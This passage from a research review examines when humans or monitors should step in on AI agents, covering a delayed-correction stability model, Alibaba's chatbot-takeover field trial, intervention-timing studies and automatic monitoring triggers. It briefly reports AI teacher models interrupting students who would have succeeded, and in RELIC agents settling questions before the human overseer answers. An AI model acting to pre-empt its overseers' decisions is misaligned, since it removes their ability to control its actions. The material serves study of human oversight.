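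- a is the share of the current error that remains after a round of discussion without a checker. If a = 1, discussion alone changes nothing.
- β (beta) is the strength of the correction, as a share of the error that the checker saw.
- δ (delta) is the delay. If δ = 2, the checker responds to the claim that the agents made two rounds ago, which they may have revised twice since.

The table shows two runs with a = 1 and δ = 2. In both, the error had been 1 for some time when checking began.

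| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, β = 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Error, β = 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

With β = 0.8, the first correction removes most of the error. But the checker is still looking at old claims, so it subtracts another 0.8 in each of the next two rounds, when the estimate is nearly right and then already too low. In round 4 it responds to the error of 0.2 from round 1 and lowers the estimate again. It doesn't respond to a negative error and start raising the estimate until round 5. By then the estimate is so low that the checker overshoots in the other direction. The error reaches 2.15 in round 8 and −3.20 in round 13, and the swings keep growing. Without a delay, the same checker would have reduced the error to 0.2 and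 then to 0.04.

With β = 0.3, the estimate also overshoots, but only to −0.26. The next swing reaches about 0.06, and the error dies away. If β were below about 0.15 at this delay, the error would shrink without crossing zero.

### How strong a correction can be

As a approaches 1, the error dies away only if

β < 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

At the limit, the error swings in a steady wave that neither grows nor shrinks. If the wave turns through an angle θ each round, the error changes by up to 2 sin(θ/2) times the wave's height between rounds. The correction produces this change and is at most β times the height, so β = 2 sin(θ/2). The timing must also match: the change runs ahead of the error by π/2 + θ/2, and the correction, which opposes the error of δ rounds ago, runs ahead by π − δθ. These angles are equal when θ = π/(2δ + 1), and substituting this into the equation for β gives the limit above.

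| Delay | β must stay below | Length of a full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 round | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 rounds | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 rounds | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

A slower checker has to correct more gently because it corrects the same old error more times before it sees any result. With a delay of five rounds, it sends six corrections based on the starting error. If each removes half of that error, together they remove three times the error, taking it from 1 to −2. For a long delay of δ rounds, the strongest correction that keeps the loop stable is close to π/(2δ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

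The limit on β is higher when discussion alone reduces the error. With a delay of two rounds and a = 0.5, β can go up to 0.78. In Itkin's full model, every agent has its own error and moves towards the agents it is connected to, some of which always hold the right answer. The equations for the whole group separate into independent equations of the simple form, each with its own a. When these values are between 0 and 1, the largest sets the limit on β, so the error that discussion reduces most slowly limits how strong the checker can be.

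Agents can also read one another's answers late. If those answers and the checker's corrections arrive with the same delay, the sum of the pull from discussion and the pull from the checker has to stay below the limit in the table. Agents that respond too strongly to answers from two rounds ago can therefore cause swings that grow over time, even without a checker.

Gentler correction leaves a larger lasting error if something keeps pushing the agents away from the truth, such as a faulty agent that repeats its claim. Suppose this push adds f to the error every round. A stable loop then settles at an error of f/(1 − a + β). With a = 1 and f = 0.1, the lasting error is 0.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.4 when β is 0.25. A checker that is five rounds behind has to keep β below 0.285 for the loop to stay stable, so it cannot bring this error below about 0.35.

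### Tests with AI agents

Itkin first tested the idea on eight questions with numerical answers. In each run, three agents revised their estimates over 21 rounds. A separate program had the true value and calculated a suggestion for each agent. It took the agent's current estimate and subtracted half the error, using the error from either the current round or five rounds earlier. According to the formula, this correction strength of 0.5 is safe without a delay but too high with a delay of five rounds.

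In five of the six models tested, the error varied more at the longer delay on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error, scaled to the size of the question, rose from 0.055 to 0.265. In these five models, the average estimate landed clearly on both sides of the truth in 96% to 100% of runs with the delay, and in at most 4% without it. In the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, this happened in 58% of the delayed runs, and the difference in variability was not statistically significant.

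This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the experiment imposed the rule it was testing. The program calculated every correction from the formula, and the agents were instructed to follow the suggestions and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The result shows that AI agents pass on a delayed correction closely enough to overshoot, but not that a checker who reads claims and looks for evidence would overshoot too. The comparison was also exploratory. The original plan counted only runs in which the estimate moved by a minimum amount, and two of the five models had no such runs without the delay.

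The second study is closer to ordinary fact-checking. In September 2026, Itkin gave 400 factual questions to three agents, alongside four scripted peers that always gave wrong answers. The checker was another copy of the same model that had a reference text, and it responded either to the latest answers or to answers from five rounds earlier. The agents revised their answers 47 times. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated over the last 24 rounds.

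The study could not determine whether the delay made errors more or less variable, because agents sometimes abstained and a few answers were unclear. Depending on whether one counts these responses as right or wrong, the average change in variability could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on one set of 200 questions and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the other. These ranges are wide, since the measure can never exceed 0.5.

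Changes in the share of correct answers were within the uncertainty.

| Questions | Correct, no delay | Correct, five rounds' delay | Change in points, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 59.8% | 61.2% | +1.5 (−0.6 to 3.7) |
| TruthfulQA | 78.1% | 79.1% | +1.0 (−0.4 to 2.2) |

The results show no sign that the delay reduced accuracy. The only clear difference was a fall in abstentions on TruthfulQA, from 12.8% to 11.6%. However, the study covered one model and had no comparison without a checker, and an AI model that had seen earlier results helped decide which unclear answers counted as correct.

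The first version of the paper, from June 2026, made stronger claims, including in its title. It concluded that correction that is too strong or too late "destabilizes factual consensus into oscillation". The September revision limits that conclusion to the mathematical model. It also corrects the delays in the numerical experiment from one and six rounds to zero and five.

Itkin also withdrew an argument that factual answers are safe from such swings because their error cannot fall below zero. The argument fails because an error can swing without falling below zero. Suppose a program gains one new fault each round, and the checker has the agents remove as many faults as it counted one round earlier. If the program starts with no faults, the number of faults runs 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and then repeats. A checker with an up-to-date count would hold the number steady at one.

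### Corrections already on the way

People overshoot when their corrections take effect late. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived and the diner is still hungry. Sterman studied this with a game in which four people run a beer retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each orders from the next, and the goods take weeks to arrive. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

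In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, orders and stocks swung widely, although customer demand changed only once. Weekly orders to the factory's production line peaked at 32 cases on average, and the teams' costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Sterman estimated that players took into account an average of 34% of the beer already on order, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

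The best version of Sterman's ordering rule counted everything on order and corrected the whole remaining gap each week. Counting corrections already made also works in the two-round example with β = 0.8. After the first correction, the checker still measures an error of 1. It deducts the 0.8 it has just corrected, which leaves 0.2, and so its second correction is only 0.16. The error falls to 0.2 and then to 0.04, as it would without a delay. This works only if the agents carry out each correction in full and nothing else changes their estimate, and a reviewer can't be sure of either.

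AI models vary in how well they do this. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) had four recent models play a version of the game in which a typhoon might close a port. They measured how much each model reduced its orders in response to goods on the way, as a percentage of its reduction for the same quantity in stock. Depending on the position in the chain, this was 69% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, 47% to 80% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 52% to 84% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It was at most 27% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which in two of the four positions ordered more when more was already coming.

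The storm warnings also raised costs the most in Sonnet's supply chain, by 169 units per run, compared with 17 to 62 in the others. Four models are too few to show that poor counting caused the increase. In normal weather, the models' orders varied less than customers' demand did, so they did not reproduce the swings in orders that Sterman's players produced. The comparison with people is rough, because Joo and colleagues used a low reasoning setting and a different pattern of customer demand from Sterman's.

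### How a human reviewer differs from the model

Itkin's model treats a belief as a single number, which suits an estimate, a budget or a time limit. Agents cannot overshoot a verdict such as "unsafe", but they can overshoot when they repair the patch. Suppose a reviewer sees that customers stay logged in for 60 minutes and asks the agents to halve the time. If the agents have already cut it to 30, they will now cut it to 15. The reviewer can avoid this by asking for 30 minutes, because that request has the same result however late it arrives.

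The corrector in the model is also always right, whereas a human reviewer can be wrong. If a reviewer believes that the installation will take 40 minutes when it will actually take 50, a stable loop with a = 1 settles on 40. Staying below the limit therefore brings the agents into line with the reviewer even when the reviewer is mistaken.

Growing swings also require repeated corrections, each based on old information. A reviewer who comments once can push the agents too far, as in the opening example, but cannot cause growing swings. The risk is greater when a reviewer writes several comments on the same draft while the agents are already acting on the first.

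Unlike the checker in the model, a person can look at the agents' current answer before responding. The delay then falls to zero, and if a = 1, corrections with β up to 1 do not overshoot. Pausing the agents while the reviewer writes has the same effect but makes them wait. We would need field evidence to know whether people who step in late do harm in practice, because the model covers only those who respond to an answer the agents have since changed.

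## Early and late human takeovers in Alibaba's customer service

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a field experiment in which workers could take over customer chats from an AI agent. The experiment involved real customers and workers doing their ordinary jobs. It is relevant to late review, where a person steps in during a task after a problem has built up. Only one agent handled each chat, so the experiment did not test panels or votes.

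### How a chat reached a person

The experiment took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Tuck's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from the Dartmouth business school where one of the researchers, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, teaches, describes the system. Software sorted incoming chats into those the agent could handle, fewer than 10%, and those that went straight to a worker. In an eligible chat, the agent identified the customer's problem, asked follow-up questions and followed Alibaba's written procedure for that kind of problem. A worker could enter in three ways:

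- A technical alarm went off when a monitoring algorithm detected a request beyond the agent's abilities.
- A frustration alarm went off when the algorithm detected that the customer was annoyed or doubted the service.
- A worker watching the chat could take over without waiting for an alarm.

After any takeover, the worker finished the chat alone.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent while answering the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 answered every chat without it. The trial lasted 17 days, and the data cover 680,676 chats from the trial and, for comparison, the two weeks before it.

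Workers took over about two-thirds of the chats they supervised in this 2024 system. Today's models are far more capable, so that share would probably be much lower now. Customers' and workers' behavior after a chat has gone wrong may have changed less.

### Faster service, lower ratings

The agent made a typical eligible chat about 15% shorter. It also lowered customers' ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% range of roughly 0.19 to 0.64. Alibaba counts a problem as unsolved if the customer comes back about it, in this study within seven days. Analysed by day, the rate of repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Analysed by hour, it rose by 2.5 points, which was statistically significant, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems.

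Lu and her co-authors then divided 11,069 supervised chats by how they ended and compared each with a similar chat from the workers who had no agent.

| Course of the chat | Chats | Rating | Repeat contacts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 4,879 | −0.007 | +0.4 points | +21% |
| Frustration alarm | 954 | −0.928 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | −0.524 | −3.2 points | +10% |
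| No takeover | 3,874 | −0.858 | −0.6 points | −48% |

The researchers measured durations in logarithms and reported the changes as percentages, which overstates large falls. This section uses the converted percentages, so the 64.6% fall they report for chats without a takeover appears here as 48%.

When workers took over after a technical alarm, customers were about as satisfied as with human-only service, although the chat took longer. After a frustration alarm, customers were much less satisfied and came back more often. When workers stepped in unprompted, ratings fell by less and repeat contacts seemed to fall, but the evidence for fewer repeat contacts is weak, with a 95% range from a fall of about 7 points to a slight rise.

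The main evidence for stepping in early is the contrast between frustration alarms and unprompted takeovers. The two groups' ratings differ by 0.4 points, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% range is −0.1 to 0.9 if the two estimates are independent. Only about 430 chats in each comparison had a rating. The difference in repeat contacts is clearer, at 9.2 points with a range of about 4 to 15.

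When each row of the table is weighted by its number of rated chats, the chats that no worker entered account for about 60% of the total fall in ratings, and those with a frustration alarm for about a quarter, so failed rescues were not the main reason for the fall either. Customers whom the agent served alone came back no more often than others, so Lu and her co-authors suspect that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. More timely takeovers would not help with that unless workers also took over chats that were going well.

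### What workers did after a late takeover

Frustration alarms usually came in the later part of a chat, when the customer's mood had already worsened, while the other takeovers mostly came earlier. The agent had handled almost seven rounds of messages before a typical frustration alarm, compared with three or four before the other takeovers. These are rough estimates, based on dividing the average number of rounds that workers handled by their average share of the chat.

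Workers put less effort into the chats they took over late, after a frustration alarm. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 9.9 when they stepped in unprompted and 10.0 after a technical alarm. A language model also rated what the workers wrote, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. Workers scored 1.47 on a three-point scale for seeking information in the chats with a frustration alarm, and about 1.6 in the others. They took the initiative, for example by explaining a problem or following up unasked, in 44% of the chats with a frustration alarm and 57% or 58% of the others. They showed about as much empathy in all three kinds of chat.

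Lu and her co-authors explain this as learned helplessness, the psychological term for the passivity of people who have come to believe that their actions make no difference. A worker who meets an angry customer late in the chat expects to fail and so makes less effort, which makes failure more likely.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the workers what they expected. After a customer has spent seven rounds describing a problem, the worker has less to ask about, so a lower score for seeking information doesn't necessarily mean the worker gave up. The researchers also cite the workers' smaller share of the chat, 43% compared with at least 60% in the other groups, but anyone who joins late will have a smaller share. The average worker received only about three frustration alarms during the trial, which gave them little chance to learn that rescues are hopeless, though these workers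 would also have met angry customers in other chats. The drop in initiative is harder to explain without assuming that the workers gave up.

### What random assignment does not cover

Alibaba assigned workers at random, and the software decided chat eligibility the same way for both groups, so the overall fall of 0.412 points is good evidence of the agent's effect. Random assignment does not make chats with different kinds of takeover comparable, because a takeover happens after the assignment and depends on how the chat goes.

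Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary civics class meant to increase voting. Researchers randomly assign students to the class, then compare voting only among those who have little interest in politics afterwards. The students who took the class and are still uninterested are the hardest to interest in politics. The uninterested students who didn't take it include many whom the class would have interested, and who are more likely to vote even without it. A useful class can therefore appear to reduce voting.

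In Alibaba's case, nobody knows which human-only chats would have set off a frustration alarm if the agent had handled them. Suppose one customer in ten is unhappy whoever serves them and gives a rating of 2, while everyone else gives a 4. If the alarm goes off for exactly the unhappy customers, chats with an alarm average 2, while human-only chats that began the same way average 3.8. Ratings in the alarm chats seem to have dropped by 1.8 points, although neither the agent nor the timing of the takeover changed anyone's rating.

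To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each supervised chat with a human-only chat that was similar on twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, including the type of problem and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. Matching addresses differences that were visible at the start. For example, payment problems made up 58% of the chats with a frustration alarm but 41% of those with a technical alarm, and matching compares payment problems mostly with other payment problems.

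Matching cannot account for what emerged later in the chat. On a five-point scale of negative feeling, the first messages in chats that led to a frustration alarm averaged 1.73, slightly calmer than the 1.84 in chats that led to a technical alarm. The opening therefore gave little sign of which customers would become angry. A customer who became angry was probably matched with one who opened in the same tone but stayed calm, which would make the late takeovers look worse than they were.

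The bias could make the unprompted takeovers look better or worse than they were. Workers may have picked chats they thought they could still save, or chats heading for serious trouble. Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

Even a perfect match would not separate the effect of timing from that of the kind of failure, because technical takeovers were mostly early and frustration takeovers mostly late. Workers who stepped in unprompted did so early. The researchers' reading of the chats suggests that these workers dealt with both kinds of problem, but Alibaba did not record which kind each takeover involved. The data therefore contain no separate group of early takeovers for frustration or of late takeovers for technical problems. Lu and her co-authors point out that workers made a similar effort after technical alarms and after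 stepping in unprompted, and conclude that timing matters more than who starts the takeover. This is a fair argument against the idea that people try harder when they choose to step in, but it does not rule out that angry customers are harder to help at any point.

Alibaba could separate the effect of timing from differences between customers by running a randomized experiment. When a customer's frustration first passed a low level, the system would hand a random half of the chats to a worker immediately and leave the other half with the agent until the usual alarm. Both halves would contain the same mix of customers, so any difference in ratings would come from the timing.

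### Takeovers at a fixed time

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a fixed takeover date at a Chinese lender. The lender randomly divided a sample of borrowers who were late with a loan payment into two halves. People phoned one half from the second day after the payment was due. AI callers with scripted replies and a recognisably synthetic voice phoned the other half until day 5, and people took over on day 6.

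By day 5, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. When an inexperienced human made the first calls, the shortfall disappeared within days, so the lasting effect may be a reaction to the AI and not just to a poor start. The data come from 2021 to 2023, and the trial compared only one takeover date with no AI, so it does not establish whether day 3 would have been better than day 6.

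Choi and colleagues also show how the cases people inherit can make their work look worse than it is. After an upgrade in 2021, the AI callers collected about 3 points more by day 5. The people who took over on day 6 then collected 3 points less, even though they did the job as well as before, because the borrowers who were easiest to persuade had already paid. Some of the poor results after Alibaba's frustration alarms may have a similar cause.

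The effect of a late takeover may depend on what the newcomer inherits. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested this with two AI models and no people. A cheaper model began each task and a stronger one took over early, midway or late, at a point set in advance. On programming tasks, the cheaper model scored 85 alone and the stronger one 95. Waiting lowered the score only slightly, from 96 after an early switch to 94 after a late one, and cut the cost from $0.052 to $0.024. On tasks that turned data into text, the score fell from 49.3 with an early switch to 45.6 with a late one. *The Handoff Tax* attributes such losses to earlier turns having already produced part of the finished product. A customer's anger is different from a partly finished product, but a human who takes over can't discard it either.

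Earlier is not always better with customers, though. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, from the Queensland University of Technology, describes research on when a failing chatbot should mention that a person is available. Customers who learned this only after the failure were generally more likely to react emotionally, but among those who felt they were participating a great deal in the exchange, the early offer had the worse effect. The research concerned offers of a person rather than takeovers, but it is a reason to test early intervention on different kinds of customer.

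### Who should watch the agent

Supervising the agent seems to have helped workers with the chats it did not handle. Their ratings on these chats rose by 0.091 points compared with workers who had no agent, and a typical chat was 1.8% shorter. The rating gain is small, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so it adds about 0.086 points to the overall average. The loss on eligible chats subtracts about 0.024. The measured effect on all chats was a rise of 0.055 points, which was not statistically significant.

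The researchers think supervising left workers more attention for their own customers. Workers had as many chats open at once as before, but they switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent six seconds less away from each one. This is a small change compared with the average time away of over 200 seconds, and it may not fully explain the better ratings.

A company could instead have some workers only supervise. In the trial, a worker dealt with about 45 chats a day, of which only two or three were eligible for the agent. Someone busy with the rest may easily miss when a supervised customer starts to lose patience. A dedicated supervisor could notice sooner and would get far more practice at rescues. But the supervisor would no longer handle ordinary chats from start to finish, and could gradually lose the knowledge of customers' problems that makes a rescue possible,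 as Mitchell and colleagues warn. The company might also lose the gain on the other chats.

The work would also be unpleasant, since most of the customers would already be annoyed with the agent. "Who wants that?" Lu asks in Tuck's article, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it. Alibaba tested only the mixed arrangement, so the advantages of dedicated supervisors are a prediction. Lu and her co-authors do not favour either arrangement in all cases, but consider dedicated supervisors most attractive where frustration is common or delay is especially harmful. They add that detecting frustration sooner with an alarm would reduce the need for them.

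Alibaba had tried a third arrangement earlier in 2024, in which the AI never spoke to the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a four-week trial with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. An AI assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution to about half of them, and the worker decided whether to send, edit or ignore each suggestion. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points, and using it raised them by an estimated 0.184. Repeat contacts did not change. The two trials involved different workers and different kinds of chat, so comparing this rise with the fall of 0.412 in the other trial gives only a rough guide. The difference fits the suspicion that customers objected more to the agent's way of communicating than to its solutions.

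Checking every message before it goes out takes a worker's time on every chat. Workers whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth also received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. When they used its suggestions, they spent more time away from that chat and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had been working well.

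## Whether people and models can tell when to step in

Alibaba's workers could take over a chat whenever they thought the agent needed help, which relies on people recognising the right moment. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested whether people can do this, using the record of an AI agent's run. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, struggled in the middle of the run but fixed a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers, after 56 actions.

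Three people read the record separately and marked the actions at which someone should have stepped in. They could choose "pause" if the agent was about to repeat a failing approach or do damage, "reflect" if it should consider other approaches, and "clarify" if it was confused but carrying on. Their instructions were to treat stepping in as the exception. But one of them marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", so Modgil discarded those marks, explained the task again and had that person start over.

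### How far three people agreed

Annotators A, B and C marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two.

Simple agreement hides this. A and B gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions (86%), but on 45 of those they agreed only that nobody needed to step in. Cohen's kappa corrects for such easy agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

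Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each marked as many actions as they actually did, but picked them at random. For A and B it is (8/56 × 6/56) + (48/56 × 50/56), or about 78%. Correcting their actual agreement for this gives a kappa of 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Pair | Actions both marked | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
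| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | −0.18 |

Krippendorff's alpha, which can measure agreement among more than two people, was 0.047 across all three annotators, far below the 0.667 that researchers usually treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The annotators also disagreed about what to do. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify", and annotator C never chose "pause".

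### Four kinds of automatic trigger

Modgil then compared four kinds of automatic trigger with the marks of one annotator, A. The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that match a mark) with recall (the share of marks that an alarm catches):

F1 = 2 × matches / (alarms + marks).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a trigger can't score well by firing all the time or hardly ever. For example, one AI judge raised 13 "reflect" alarms and matched two of A's five marks. Its precision was 15% (2/13), its recall 40% (2/5) and its F1 score 0.22 (4/18).

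The simplest triggers used a program that estimates what a human developer would feel after each success or failure. They fired when estimated frustration, confusion or total negative emotion passed a fixed level. In all five runs that Modgil tested, estimated frustration passed that level between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed above it until the end. Depending on the run and the emotion, the triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, which was too often to identify a particular moment to step in.

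Modgil first attributed the constant alarms to agents not recovering from difficulty as people do, but withdrew that explanation in the second version of the paper. The program never let emotions fade during these tests, and none of its eight rules could lower frustration. The agents' language suggested recovery in 21 of 218 steps, but the program could not count it. The constant alarms are therefore a fault of this program, and a monitor that can register recovery might do better.

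Another kind of trigger used the agent's estimated emotions along with patterns in its actions, such as running the same command three times in five actions with at least two errors. Another searched the agent's written reasoning for signs of hesitation or going in circles. Modgil gives no separate scores for these two but concludes that all four kinds matched the marks poorly.

For the fourth kind, AI models read the annotators' instructions and judged every action, using either the agent's last three thoughts or the whole record up to that point. The small model gpt-5.4-mini never raised an alarm. The larger gpt-5.4 raised only four with the short context, and none matched an annotator's mark. With the full record, it raised 8 "pause" alarms and 18 "reflect" alarms, and one of each matched. Claude raised alarms in both versions. Its 0.22 is the highest score in the detailed results, although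 the abstract gives a range of up to about 0.40. Marking every action as "reflect" would have scored 0.16.

Judging this one run in both versions cost $1.19 with gpt-5.4-mini and $13.87 with gpt-5.4, about 12 times as much. Modgil's figure of 90 times seems to come from comparing the larger model with an earlier, cheaper test of the smaller one. Claude ran on a subscription, so it has no separate price. Claude's results were unstable. In an earlier test with the same settings, it raised 6 "reflect" alarms instead of 13 and scored 0.55 instead of 0.22.

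### Whose right moment

A trigger that scores low against one person's marks is not necessarily bad, because another person would also score poorly. B's marks, treated as alarms, score 0.43 against A's, even when the kind of intervention is ignored. C's score 0.26 against A's and 0 against B's. A system that copied A perfectly would look mediocre when tested against B's marks and worse against C's, so anyone who claims that a system steps in "at the right moment" needs to say whose judgement it was tested against.

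The evidence is thin, since it comes from three people and one run. The measures are also strict, because two people who mark neighbouring actions count as disagreeing. Modgil notes that people and triggers often flagged the same late stretch of the run, roughly actions 29 to 50, so they may agree more on a period than on an exact action.

The timing of help may still matter even if annotators disagree about when to step in. The agent fixed the bug without help, but help might have saved time. A more direct test, which would not require the annotators to agree, would restart the agent from several points, give it the same help at each and compare the results.

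Part of the disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using an agent to carry out 400 tasks on websites, such as finding a flight. Users fell into four groups. Some almost never stepped in, some did so rarely and late and then finished the task themselves, and some kept swapping control with the agent. The fourth group stepped in earlier, made a brief correction and handed control back. People stepped in to fix mistakes and get past awkward web pages. They also stepped in to state preferences they had not thought to mention until they saw the agent go against them, and an outside judge could hardly have predicted these interventions.

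Huq and colleagues asked models to predict at each step whether the user would step in. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older models, had F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.29, while predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26. Training a smaller model on the users' records raised its score only to 0.30. That model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same share as always predicting that the user would not step in. Models trained on one group's habits generally predicted that group best, which suggests that a system should learn when a particular reviewer wants to be asked.

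### Models that interrupt early

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people and models watch a small AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, solve problems. The watcher, called the teacher, saw the reasoning of the small model, called the student, 50 characters at a time. The teacher could interrupt once with a message, and the student then continued from that point. Four models acted as teachers on 1,500 mathematics problems, programming problems and brain teasers, and 50 people did so on 30 of the brain teasers.

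Half of the people watched the reasoning unfold, and the other half read all of it before deciding whether and where they would have interrupted. The models did both tasks. In the full-information version, they also saw the student's answer and whether it was right.

| On the 30 brain teasers | People, as it unfolds | People, full information | Models, as it unfolds | Models, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
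| Stepped in | 74% | 79% | 94% | 71% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% | 63% | 24% | 57% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 40% | 72% | 0% |

The models therefore interrupted more often and much earlier than people. With full information, the models waited longer and left every successful student alone, while people changed their behavior much less. This may be partly because people knew the solution in both versions, so they learned less from the rest of the reasoning. Some people also stepped in when the student was going to be right anyway, either to praise it or to point out a faulty step.

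The models also tended to step in early. Across all 1,500 problems, they stepped in 90% of the time, on average 18% of the way through. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the students who would have succeeded alone. Gemini 3 Flash held back more, interrupting only 13% of such students on the mathematics problems. The tendency to step in early therefore varies among AI models.

When teachers stepped in as the reasoning unfolded, 25.5% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of about 20 points. When teachers had full information, the net gain was 30 points and only 1.2% of interventions did harm. But these teachers also knew which students had failed, so they had almost no right answers to turn wrong, and the comparison alone doesn't show that waiting is better.

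A fairer comparison counts only the students who would have been wrong. The published rates imply that these students received about six in ten of the early interventions and nearly all of the later ones. Among them, early help corrected roughly 40% of the wrong answers and later help roughly a third. The later group contained more brain teasers, so these figures do not show that early help was better, but they suggest that the main advantage of waiting was knowing which students did not need help. A reviewer who waits for a panel's verdict gets only part of that advantage, because the reviewer usually does not know whether the verdict is right.

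The experiment also does not show that people's later interruptions worked better, because it compared people with models only on what they wrote and when, not on how students then performed. The models gave away the full solution in 14.2% of their interventions as the reasoning unfolded, compared with 5.4% for people. Giving away the solution is a fault in a teacher, because the student is meant to learn, and the help did not make students measurably better at new problems of the same kind. When agents check a patch, the aim is a correct decision, so a message that gives the correct answer may be what they need.

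### Pausing the agents or letting them continue

Even a person who recognises when to step in needs time to read and decide. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which teams of software agents turn repeated problems into binding rules for later work. Four co-authors who had not helped build the system tried two ways of taking part in it. In one, they saw most of the agents' activity directly. In the other, an AI "secretary" summarised the work and raised only the matters that needed a person.

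The testers found the second version easier to follow, but they were still too slow to keep up with the agents. The agents kept working while a person read or decided, and another agent with enough authority could settle a question before the person answered. Pausing the agents prevented this but slowed the whole team to the person's pace. These observations come from four insiders and include no measurements of time or errors, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

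Reichel and colleagues use "deliberate pacing" to mean adjusting when agents proceed so that people can oversee them. They reviewed 20 sources on why developers slow down, most of which assume that people write the code themselves. People can think about a feature while they code it, but an agent can finish one before anyone has considered whether it is worth having. Their argument for pausing before important decisions is reasonable, but they have not yet tested it.

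| Arrangement | What Du and colleagues observed | What the two papers propose or predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pause while the person decides | The work stays as it was, but the team waits | Du and colleagues suggest waiting only for irreversible actions. Reichel and colleagues suggest pausing before agents carry out important decisions |
| Continue while the person decides | Useful work goes on, but agents can settle the question first | Du and colleagues suggest continuing reversible work, slowing some tasks, or setting a deadline after which another authorised member may decide |
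| Review afterwards | Not tested | Reichel and colleagues expect less chance to influence the result and more rework |

A simple calculation shows when pausing saves time. Suppose a person needs w minutes to answer and rejects the agents' decision with probability p. If the agents pause, the delay is always w. If they continue, there is no delay when the person approves, but a rejection wastes the w minutes of work and adds u minutes to undo it. The average delay is then p(w + u), so pausing is faster only when

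p × u > (1 − p) × w.

If an answer takes 30 minutes and the person rejects one decision in ten, a pause saves time only if undoing the work would take more than four and a half hours. If the reviewer answers within three minutes, that limit falls to 27 minutes, so pausing is worthwhile in many more cases. The calculation counts only time and does not apply to harm that nobody can undo, which supports the proposal to pause before irreversible steps. It also assumes that the agents have nothing else to do. If they can work on something unrelated, pausing only the disputed part loses much less time.

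Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review afterwards. They intend to measure how well developers notice, understand and influence the agents' decisions, along with the effort, delay and rework involved.

### Experiments on when a person enters

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that randomly assigned when a person joins agents checking one another's work. The closest experiment, in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested human involvement in a single agent's work. The researchers had 248 people use an agent based on GPT-3.5, an old model much weaker than current ones, for six simulated everyday tasks. They assigned each person to edit the agent's plan, supervise its actions as it carried out the plan, do both or do neither.

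Overall, the condition made no significant difference to how often the result was correct. The averages hide opposite effects on individual tasks, though.

| Task | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan, error in carrying it out) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
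| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

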